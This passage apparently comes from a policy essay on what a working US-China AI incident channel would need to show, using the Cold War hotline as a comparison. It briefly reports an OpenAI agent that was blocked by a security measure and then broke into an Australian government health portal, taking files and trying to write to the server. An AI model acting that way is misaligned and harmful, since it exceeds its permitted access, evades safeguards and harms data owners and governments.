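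Some American supporters of dialogue defend it with reasons that could make Beijing wary. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former US officials argue safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They may be right, and the argument could persuade sceptics in Congress. But it also gives Beijing a good reason to send diplomats who know little about the technology.

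A sceptic could add that China has cut off security contacts before. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. In July 2024 Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan. Neither dispute was about the subject of the talks. The balloon case is more worrying for an incident channel, because the contact failed during the kind of crisis it was supposed to help with.

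The record since 2024 partly supports both sides of this argument. Export controls have not prevented leaders from meeting or from agreeing on general principles. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes warm words between the presidents alongside unresolved disputes over AI chips. But in two and a half years the governments have published only one commitment on nuclear weapons and one sentence about an incident channel. The sceptics have so far been right that the talks would produce little of substance, but perhaps not about why. Mistrust is one explanation. Another is that the two governments move slowly and disagree about who should attend.

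### What a working channel would have to show

The Cold War hotline is a useful comparison. American and Soviet representatives signed the agreement in June 1963, and the line, a telegraph link and not a telephone, came into use that August. An annex to the agreement specified the equipment and the route of the cable, and operators at each end tested the line regularly. The September 2026 texts contain no comparable details. The governments may have settled them in private, but outsiders would need some public evidence before they could call the channel a working one:

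- Each government has named an office that sends and receives notices at any hour.
- The two sides have agreed which incidents require a notice and how soon.
- Officials have sent test messages, and engineers at each end understood them in the same way.
- The channel has carried at least one real notice, even if the governments publish only the date.

Two incidents described in the CCTV report show how hard the second item will be. In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI was collecting Australian health data when a security measure blocked it. The agent got into a government health portal, took internal files and tried to write to the server. According to the magazine Information Age, the Australian government was not told until September. A channel between governments can't pass on warnings faster than the companies that run the models report incidents. If the portal had been Chinese,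 Washington could have gone months with nothing to report, and Beijing might have discovered the intrusion first and assumed an intelligence agency was behind it.

The other incident was military. CNN reported in September that an analyst working for the US armed forces had used a chatbot that wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. American forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer reread the analyst's report and found that AI had helped to write it.

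Bessent's rule would not have prevented a mistaken boarding, because humans were involved at every stage. They did not know they were relying on a machine's error. Washington also might not have reported the case. The officer caught the mistake in time, and admitting it would have embarrassed the armed forces and revealed how they use AI. But if the ship had been Chinese and the boarding had begun, a quick message could have helped Beijing see it as a mistake. A definition that covers only completed accidents would leave out near misses like this one, which are often the least harmful way to learn what might go wrong.

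The channel would also have to keep working during a dispute over another issue. The Commerce Department's restrictions of 16 November could have been an early test, but nobody outside the two governments knows whether the channel was open that week. If Beijing sent a notice and Washington answered it, both within days of a new chip rule, that would be stronger evidence that the channel can survive such disputes.
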